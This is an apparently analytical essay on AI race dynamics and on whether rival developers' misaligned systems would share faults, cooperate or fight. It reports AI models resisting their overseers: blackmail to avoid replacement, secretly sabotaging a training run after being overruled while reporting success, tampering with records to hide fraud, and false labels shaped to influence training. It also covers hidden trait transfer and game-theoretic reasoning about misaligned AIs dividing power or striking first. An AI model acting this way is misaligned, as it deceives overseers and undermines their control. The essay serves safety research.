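Extra teams also raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, from 50 to 80 per cent with the same numbers. But they can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and with many teams the winner is rarely a weak one. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

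Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is usually more dangerous, and never safer, when all the teams know where everyone stands than when none of them do. Public rankings of frontier models would then be a hazard in themselves. But teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't see that a rival has slowed down and slow down in return.

### Why additional players can reduce recklessness

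Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of players. Each of *N* players decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some level, which no player knows, it destroys everyone. If any player passes that level, all of them lose 1. Otherwise they compete for a prize worth π, and a player's chance of winning grows with the strength of its technology. An exponent α sets how much strength matters. When α is near zero, the prize is almost a lottery, and when α is very large, the strongest player nearly always wins.

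All the players end up with equally loose restrictions. The loosest player determines the danger, so a player with tighter restrictions could relax them to the same level and gain strength without adding to it. The player who wants the prize most therefore sets the level, and its more careful rivals match it.

If risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn shows that the chance of catastrophe in the least dangerous equilibrium is

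1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

When π is 0.1, players care ten times as much about avoiding catastrophe as about winning. The chance of catastrophe is then as follows.

| Players | Strength moderately decisive (α = 3) | Strength very decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk, so the first rival creates the risk and further rivals partly reduce it. Fearing catastrophe much more than losing helps little. When strength is very decisive, two players with this fear still accept a risk of about 42 per cent. They could do worse, because it is always also an equilibrium for no player to have any restrictions. If everyone else has dropped theirs, a player who keeps its own only becomes weaker.

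The two models differ on the effect of adding competitors because they make different assumptions about when a player suffers from the danger it adds. In the version of the Armstrong model where nobody knows any capabilities, a team that cuts its safety slightly suffers from the extra risk only if it wins. With *n* teams that happens one time in *n*, so each extra team reduces the harm a team can expect from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's endangers itself whether or not it would have won the prize. That danger hardly changes as players join, but the benefit of loosening shrinks, because a small increase in strength is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

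Polborn's players also start out identical, so none of them has a lead. The model can therefore show the effect of adding a competitor, but not of narrowing the gap between competitors. Only the Armstrong model connects the size of that gap to the risk.

Neither model has several systems failing separately. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's AI. Polborn's players all stop at the same looseness and face one unknown limit, so either all their systems are past it or none is. This corresponds to the "always one fate" column of the earlier table. The comforting result about the number of players depends on this shared limit. If each player had its own unknown limit and made the same choices as before, the chance of at least one failure with α = 30 would be 66 per cent for two players and 85 per cent for five. Players facing separate limits would probably choose differently, so these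 figures show only how much the assumption matters.

In most later models, risk rises with the number of labs, as the pessimists argue. In Gan's model, each lab counts only its own share of the industry's risk and has more rivals to take the prize from as labs join. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by AI Futures Project and tuned the contest to match an assumed speed, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of risk, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan worked out. Gan also cites a 2026 paper by Polborn and two co-authors in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Polborn's earlier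 finding therefore does not hold in general, even in his own work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm every player equally. The harm therefore cancels out of their decisions about when to move, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone.

Experiments with people give these models only modest support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants did not behave differently under maximum risks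 of 60 and 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make an unsafe move in the next round. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker and depended on the player's previous move. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players also risked only their own winnings, not everyone's survival. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that a narrow gap makes them reckless.

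If racing does raise each system's chance of misalignment, for example from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability of two or more failures among three independent systems rises from 0.216 to 0.5. The failures would also be less independent, because the race would be a common cause of them, as when it pushes all the developers to shorten testing in the same few months.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the rule Δ/*e*, since how careful the company can be depends on how far ahead it is. It fits Polborn's model equally well, because in that model a company that restrains itself alone loses strength without reducing the danger, which depends on its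 least careful rival. The policy is good evidence that a leading developer reasons about its rivals as race models assume, but we can't tell from it which model is right.

The pauses later that year fit the Armstrong model less well. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It announced a broader pause in September after another incident. Anthropic suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer. The two companies were almost level at the time, so under a literal reading of the model they should have taken almost no care.

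There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, the pauses were partial and mostly short, and a company that stops some of its training for two weeks delays itself by at most half a month. Second, the pauses followed accidents. In both models the only bad outcomes are losing the race and a catastrophe, but a real company whose system breaks into another firm also has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. Those consequences fall on the company itself, so it has a reason to stop even if its rivals do not. A misaligned system that behaved well until it was ready to take power would give its developer no such reason.

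Repeated choices may explain the pauses better than a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the better system is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high they can settle into "pacing", in which the leader waits until either safety research or its rival catches up, and then neither firm outruns safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

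In that middle range, pausing alone is unattractive even to a firm that would prefer a joint pause. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing. An alarming accident could lead both to pause by convincing them that the risk is higher than they had thought, which would fit the timing of the 2026 pauses. However, the costs to each company would also explain the pauses.

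Public support for slowing down is weaker evidence than an actual pause. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the frontier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Racing firms would often say the same, because in most of these models every player would be better off if all of them slowed down together, but each still gains by going faster alone.

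Whether such an agreement could last depends partly on how much firms can see of each other's work. Suppose a company's new systems stay hidden for three months and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. A firm that secretly breaks the agreement can then gain a month and a half on its rival before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, over a range of risks, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, and they suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because information about a rival's position makes a one-off race fiercer but also lets firms that have agreed to slow down catch a cheat early.

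The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, because each lab still gains just as much from getting ahead, although audits might reduce the risk by making labs work harder on safety. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of a twentieth would reduce the chance of catastrophe in a three-way race only from 75 to 54 per cent. A common rule on how much computing power labs put into research, with safety left at a twentieth, would reduce it to 6 per cent, but the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18.

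## Would different developers' systems be misaligned in different ways? Comparative tests

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that competing developers' systems would probably be either all aligned or all misaligned. Training an advanced system costs far more than running one, so he expected most organisations to use copies of the first advanced system instead of training their own. A few would compete anyway, such as a state that didn't want to depend on another state's AI. But a failed training run is very expensive, so their safest choice would be to copy an approach that had already worked. Developers would also use each system to help build the next, and a fault in the first could carry over to its successors. Reckless newcomers could eventually afford such a system too, but by then the best systems would be far more capable than theirs.

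If Hubinger is right, people would rarely have an aligned system to use against a misaligned one, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the first developer succeeded at alignment.

Close races weaken this argument. Epoch AI's September index listed ten developers, so the cost of training has not stopped rivals from building their own systems. A follower can copy a method only after the leader has proved it, and a follower one month behind must have done most of its work before it could see how the leader's system turned out. The two systems may still be alike, because both companies read the same research and hire from the same small group of people.

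A hurried follower might also copy the parts of the method that make a system capable and skip the parts that make it safe. Hubinger replied that every developer would want an aligned system and that reusing the earlier alignment method would be the easiest way to get one. That is convincing if the alignment work takes little time or effort, or is hard to separate from the rest of training. If it takes months of extra testing, a follower trying to catch up has a strong reason to leave it out.

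The main disagreement was about *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a general model to particular tasks and shapes how it behaves. One critic expected developers to use the same algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and thought that alignment depended heavily on the data. Hubinger thought that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only changes which task it does and leaves its underlying goals alone. Small differences between companies' training hardly matter if Hubinger is right, but could produce an aligned system at one company and a misaligned one at another if the critic is right. Researchers can't yet test this on systems that could take power, but they can measure how similar today's models are.

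### Do models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. They tested this with 71 models on 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the models agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

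Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On Helm, agreement was only 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, but more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. This suggests that capable models become alike whoever builds them. On Hugging Face, however, the same increase in accuracy added only 5 points, less than sharing a company (nearly 7) or a base architecture (nearly 8).

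Some models also have more in common than their developers disclose. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two very accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

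similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 49 per cent of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on another 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), so chance agreement is 0.52. If the models actually agree on 76 per cent, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

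Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models, those fine-tuned to follow requests. The instruction-tuning result is some evidence against the view that fine-tuning makes different companies' models less alike.

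However, models can make the same mistakes about chemistry or law without sharing the same goals. The studies also measure correlation across thousands of questions, whereas the odds of several systems being misaligned depend on how misalignment correlates across developers. To measure that directly, researchers would need to see many developers train powerful systems, preferably several times each, and check which systems were misaligned.

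### Blackmail in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested how 16 models from several developers behaved when their interests conflicted with their employer's. Each model had access to a fictional company's emails and could act on its own. In one scenario, it discovered that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace the model with another AI system. iAfrica reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 in 79 per cent. VentureBeat reported a range of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models.

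Anthropic's researchers concluded that the problem was "a sign of a more fundamental risk" rather than a quirk of one company's approach (Fortune, 2025). They built the scenarios around known weaknesses of Claude, which makes the high rates for other companies' models more striking. But they also deliberately limited the models' choices, and different systems will look alike when they have few options.

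*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, blackmailed in 9 per cent and 1 per cent of samples. The researchers had to modify the scenario for these models, so the figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 80 per cent. If even part of the difference is real, models from one company can differ more than models from rival companies. Bowman and colleagues advise reading such tests as "existence proofs" that every model will do these things under some prompts, and not as measures of how misaligned each one is.

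### When two companies tested each other's models

The figures for o3 and o4-mini appeared in a wider exchange in June and July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude started from 250 prompts, inventing situations and playing the users. It produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model scored them, usually without being told which model it was judging.

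Models from different companies shared many faults. All the models except o3 showed some *sycophancy* (excessive agreement and praise). Every model sometimes ended up encouraging a simulated user's apparent delusions, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often. Every model also occasionally leaked information to expose what looked like serious wrongdoing. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with plainly harmful projects much more readily than Claude Sonnet 4 or o3 did. In encouraging delusions and helping with harmful projects, the models that behaved most alike came from different companies.

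Other traits did differ by developer. OpenAI's models mentioned consciousness about a quarter as often as the Claude models and much more firmly denied having any point of view of their own.

The comparison was not fully even, because Anthropic's software for running the tests had been designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. The results also dated quickly. By the time the companies published them in August, OpenAI (2025) had already launched GPT-5 and said that it was substantially less sycophantic.

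### Different failures in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the differences between developers were much clearer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new simulations on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

In one simulation, a model works as a research agent at an AI company. Its team plans to train another model in a way that removes internal features connected with introspection, and the project leader has already overruled the agent's objection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros so that the training would run normally but remove nothing. It reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

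In another simulation, the founder of a failing start-up asks the model to help close the company. The files show that he has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide this from investors. Lynch and colleagues counted how often each model created or changed company records in a way that could conceal evidence against him. They ran each model 20 times in both simulations and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

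In a further experiment, researchers asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an order, either to help with research meant to distress AI systems or to support mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was no. But the researchers warned in the prompt that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to behave that way. They used 18 transcripts and asked each judge for 90 labels.

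| Model | Interfered with the training run (of 20) | Interfered secretly (of 20) | Tampered with records (of 20) | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 12% |
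| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 1 | 17 | 14% |

No model behaved worst on every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one that repeatedly sabotaged the training run in secret, but it almost never gave a wrong label. DeepSeek V4 altered the founder's records every time. The Claude models tampered with records much less often than most of their rivals, but frequently gave a false label to protect behaviour they treated as right.

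The false labels are the closest thing in these tests to a value that one company's models share and its rivals' models lack. When the prompt instead said that "compliant" transcripts would be used to discourage the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 per cent. The correct answer hadn't changed, so the stated consequence was driving its labels. Several Claude models still sometimes gave the false label when the researchers let them decline to answer.

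Part of the contrast comes from how Lynch and colleagues searched for failures. They adjusted the details until some model misbehaved, and they warn that a model's low rate may only mean they hadn't found the version that would make it misbehave. They had refined the sabotage simulation mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The refusals in the labelling experiment's transcripts were on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so other companies' models might give false labels about other subjects.

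This kind of selection can't explain the fraud results as easily. The researchers had developed that simulation mostly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, yet Claude Opus 4.5 tampered with records in only 2 of 20 runs. xAI's Grok 4.3 did so in 19 of 20, and DeepSeek V4 in all 20. Overall, the five Claude models tampered in 14 per cent of their runs and the two OpenAI models in 75 per cent.

The samples are large enough to distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from the models that never interfered secretly, but too small to rank those models. A model that never sabotages a project in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence.

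The 2025 and 2026 results can be reconciled. Models from different companies share some broad tendencies. For example, all the models in the sabotage simulation interfered at least occasionally when they objected to a task. How often models interfere, whether they hide it and which causes prompt it depend much more on the particular model. This favours Hubinger's critic on fine-tuning, at least for present systems. Because of these differences, a test that catches a fault in one company's model could easily miss a fault in another's, but a fault in one model is also weaker evidence that rival models share it.

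### Can a model inherit another model's traits?

Distillation may also make rival systems alike. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that it can pass on traits even when the training data contains no mention of them. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

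This hidden transfer works mainly when teacher and student share a *base model*, the general model that a developer produces before fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a direct comparison using a million number sequences from a cat-loving version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Another copy of Qwen trained on these sequences named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. Meta's Llama, which has a different base, named it in only a few per cent after the same training, up from none in 1,000 answers before. Each setting had only one run, but smaller repeat experiments showed the same gap.

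*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers evidence for the same conclusion. Its experiments looked for a direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to each of ten traits. Directions taken from one variant of the OLMo-3 model helped predict what a sister variant wrote under the influence of the same traits, even when it wrote only numbers. Directions taken from one model family did not help predict what models from another family wrote.

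If hidden transfer were limited to models with a common base, it would do little to give the same faults to rivals that train their own models from scratch. Draganov and colleagues found that traits can also pass between different base models through natural language, although the text still contained associations with the trait that an inspector might notice. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), however, reports that a trait passed through faithful paraphrases that keyword analysis could not distinguish, even when the text expressed the opposite sentiment. If such paraphrases also work across model families, a follower that distils the leader's answers could inherit some of its faults without any sign of them in the data.

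Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model instead of changing all its weights. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the instructions that accompanied the question. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50 per cent when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 13 per cent when the test used none.

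However, a model can retain a trait that doesn't appear in its answers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows three lines of Qwen models through ten generations, each trained on the outputs of the one before. The trait appeared in 56 per cent of responses after the first step and in 21 per cent by the tenth generation. Without the model's usual opening instruction, the trait vanished from the tenth generation's answers, but a measurement of internal activity still detected it.

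These experiments involve small models and mostly harmless preferences. They give more support to Hubinger's claim that a fault can persist through one company's successive systems than to his claim that rivals will share it. Companies that fine-tune the same open-weight model are an exception, since they start from the same base.

### Similar behaviour and shared goals

Two systems can behave identically and still work against each other. In the blackmail scenario, the company planned to replace each model with another AI system. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro was going to replace Claude Opus 4. Claude would resist in order to keep its position, and Gemini might do the same if the roles were reversed. Their blackmail rates are nearly equal, but only one of them can keep the job. Similarly, one participant in the debate with Hubinger cited the very similar planes flown by rival air forces in both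 world wars as evidence that competitors' designs converge. Those air forces still fought each other despite the similarity of their planes.

Whether similar systems would be allies depends on whether their goals refer to the system that has them. If two systems both want as few reported crimes as possible, they don't have to care which of them runs the police. But if each wants to run the police itself, they can't both succeed, even though their goals are in one sense the same. Philosophers call such goals *indexical*, after words like "me" and "here" that refer to different things depending on who uses them. Even exact copies of one model could conflict in this way if each copy cared about its own survival.

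Systems that behave differently may also share an aim. In the sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro often interfered secretly, while Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs, but both may have been trying to protect another model's capacity for introspection. Someone who compared only their honesty would see a large difference and miss this possible shared aim.

A common cause of misalignment can therefore produce either allies or rivals. Hubinger expected similar training methods to produce similar wrong goals, because training tends to favour simple substitutes for what developers want. Another participant expected such failures to produce more or less random goals that would differ between systems. If Hubinger is right, misaligned systems whose simple goal is about the outside world may pursue much the same future, but systems with a goal like "increase *my* reward" will be competitors.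 The measurements of correlated errors and harmful behaviour can't distinguish between these cases.

### Why present models can't settle the question

Traits change quickly even between models from the same company. Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the founder's records in 13 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests. These changes happened within months, so comparing today's models is a poor guide to future systems, which may be trained quite differently.

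Changes in test results may also come from models recognising the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be an evaluation, while other companies' models did so in at most 2 runs each. Lynch and colleagues found only a slight difference between runs with and without such remarks, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. If developers train away every failure the tests reveal, the resulting systems may have better goals or may be better at recognising tests, and the scores could look the same in either case.

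Current models also haven't had a realistic chance to take power, so even a misaligned one would have had good reason to cooperate, whatever its goals. In the simulations, the most a model could gain was keeping an imaginary job, stopping an experiment or influencing how a developer trained later models. Varying these situations won't show researchers what a more capable system would do if it could realistically expect to take power.

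## Would misaligned rivals fight or strike a deal? Arguments from bargaining theory

Nobody can yet test how two systems capable of taking power would treat each other, so most reasoning about it borrows from the study of war. Because war is costly, rational leaders should normally prefer a deal within the bargaining range. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. He treated each state as a single agent that calculates its own advantage, which is a crude picture of a government but may fit a capable AI system better.

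### The splits that beat fighting

Suppose two misaligned systems, A and B, both want control of the world's data centres, and call the whole prize 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side a tenth of the prize. On average, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore accepts any share above 0.5 and B any share above 0.3, so every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 beats fighting for both. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *a* and *b*, the bargaining range for A's share is

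p − a to p + b

The width of the range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, 0.2 in the example. Fearon measures these losses relative to the prize, so the range narrows as the stakes rise. If the prize is the whole future and each side would lose only a hundredth of it by fighting, A's share has to fall between 0.59 and 0.61. But if humans might notice the war and shut both systems down, each side can expect to lose much more by fighting, and the range widens again.

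Two systems with incompatible goals can still both prefer a deal to a war. Suppose one wants to fill the universe with paperclips and the other wants to fill it with pencils, and each has an even chance of winning a war. If each system considers twice as much of its product twice as good, then half the universe for certain is worth as much to it as an even chance of all of it, and a deal also avoids the losses of a war. A bargaining range therefore exists despite the incompatible goals. It doesn't protect humans, though, because the two systems divide the whole universe between themselves and leave nothing for anyone else.

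### When neither side knows who would win

A deal can fail because both sides are too optimistic. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7. A then wants at least 0.5 of the prize and B at least 0.6, which add up to more than the whole. Two rational systems with the same evidence shouldn't disagree like this, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information, such as a weapon or plan the other side doesn't know about.

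Each side could tell the other how strong it is, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose B knows that A's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.8 and considers the two equally likely. A weak A would settle for 0.3, while a strong A would want 0.7. If B offers 0.7, A accepts in either case and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7, but a strong A fights and B expects only 0.1 from the war, so B averages 0.4. B therefore does better with the low offer, despite its 50 per cent risk of war. A strong A would like to convince B of its strength, but a weak A would make the same claims, so B has no reason to believe them.

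AI systems would have a lot they could hide from rivals. Satellites can help estimate a rival's data centre capacity but can't show which algorithms run inside, according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post about conflict between states. Proving an advantage may also destroy it. For example, if A knows of a flaw in B's security, A can't demonstrate this without giving B a chance to fix the flaw.

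Fearon was unsure how often hidden strength causes wars. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took a rival's firmness as a sign that their own side was more likely to lose, although they often changed their minds about how willing the rival was to fight. Hidden willingness to fight could be the larger problem for AI systems too, because a misaligned system that has concealed its goals from its developers has probably also concealed them from its rivals.

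Small leads make this worse. If one system is a year ahead, both can probably tell which would win. If the lead is a few weeks, even they may not know which is ahead, just as Epoch's index could not clearly separate the top two companies in September. And if either system improves quickly, an accurate estimate of its strength may be out of date before they finish negotiating.

### When a promise would not last

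Two sides can understand each other perfectly and still fight because of a commitment problem. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims in the months before it went to war in 1939.

Suppose A's developer leads by a month, and A has crossed the dangerous threshold but B has not. A would win a war today with probability 0.9, but once B catches up, that probability will fall to 0.6. If each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, war now is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to A. If A waits, B will be able to get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 by fighting, so A can't expect to keep more than 0.7. B would promise to take only a tenth of the prize in return for being left alone, and A would accept if it believed the promise. But B could get three times as much by fighting a month later, so A doesn't believe the promise and attacks now.

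In this example, the declining side attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the total cost of war. A's chance falls by 0.3 and war costs 0.2, so A attacks. Had A's chance started at 0.7, the two could have made a deal. Powell shows that the same mechanism explains all the commitment problems Fearon described, because each leads to war when power shifts by more than the two sides can gain from peace. Speed also matters. During a slow shift, the rising side can give its rival extra benefits, but if power shifts within weeks, it has very little time to do so.

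This can happen even if A doesn't fear an attack by B. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights to avoid the *peace* it would have to accept later. So the danger remains even if each system knows exactly what the other wants and neither enjoys fighting.

An attack to stop a rival catching up seems most likely when the leader has enough time to strike but not enough to secure its position. If A leads by only a few days, it may not have time to organise an attack before B catches up. If it leads by several years, A may have won before it has any serious rival, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare how fast the first system gains power with the lag before the second one appears. Misaligned systems at different companies a few weeks or months apart may fall between these two cases, where an attack is most likely.

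The follower can be the declining side instead. If A's research accelerates and B's does not, B's chance of winning might fall from 0.4 today to 0.1 next month. Fighting now would give B 0.3, and A could later refuse to give it more than 0.2. B therefore attacks now, although it will probably lose. The risk of a fight may depend as much on whether a small lead is about to shrink or grow as on its size.

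Attacking first can also be an advantage in itself. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim won't be around to retaliate. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. A would then attack unless its share was at least 0.65, and B would attack unless its share was at least 0.45. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no peaceful split is stable. With a smaller advantage, such as 0.65 against 0.55, a split is stable if A's share is between 0.55 and 0.65, but that range is only half as wide as it would be with no first-strike advantage.

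Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually make other causes of war worse and rarely start wars alone. AI systems might be an exception if one could delete the other's copies in a surprise attack. A system with copies hidden in many places could survive to retaliate, which would reduce the advantage of striking first. But two systems that have only just crossed the dangerous threshold may not have had time to spread, so a surprise attack could be unusually effective.

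Computing power is also hard to bargain over because it is both part of the prize and a means of winning it. If A hands over some of its computers to keep the peace, B can use them to demand more. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. The resulting war was costly for both countries. Fearon adds that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible concession sharply changes the odds of winning. A system can hand over computers a few at a time, but it can't do that with a copy of its weights, which might give away its whole advantage at once.

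Fearon's remaining explanation for war is that some disputes are over things the two sides can't share. In the example from the blackmail tests, only one of two models can keep a job. But they could draw lots. If the draw gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, and both do better than by fighting. Powell argues that the real obstacle is again commitment. If A loses the draw, it can still expect 0.5 from fighting, so it fights. A's overall chance of getting the prize is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.84, so B has no reason to accept the draw.

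A side that is gaining strength can sometimes avert a preventive war by giving some of that strength away. AI systems may find this easier than states do. A system B that is gaining strength could let its rival A control some of its computers, or give A a copy of the algorithm that is making B stronger. B could keep using the algorithm after sharing it, whereas a country that gives its neighbour a province loses it. A would still have to check that B was not holding back something better.

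People who study states disagree about how likely AI is to cause a preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a greater than 50 per cent chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. No other country could then hold it to its earlier promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers it very difficult for the United States to reassure rivals who are confident that America would gain such an advantage and abuse it, but more practical if they are unsure.

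*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, may be unable to destroy a rival's AI programme, or may be deterred by the rival's nuclear weapons. But they might attack anyway if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very rapidly. Misaligned systems would lack some of these reasons not to attack. They would know from their own experience what AI can do, and a rival that runs in only a few data centres might be easier to destroy than a national programme.

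### How AI systems could make deals that last

AI systems may be able to commit to agreements in ways that people and states cannot. One system could let another inspect its code and confirm that it will keep a promise. More ambitiously, the two could replace themselves with a single system that pursues both their goals.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about AI, compared two ways for companies to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make managers and employees serve the company's interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems. They could do it by building a third AI, which would have no private interests if it were designed correctly.

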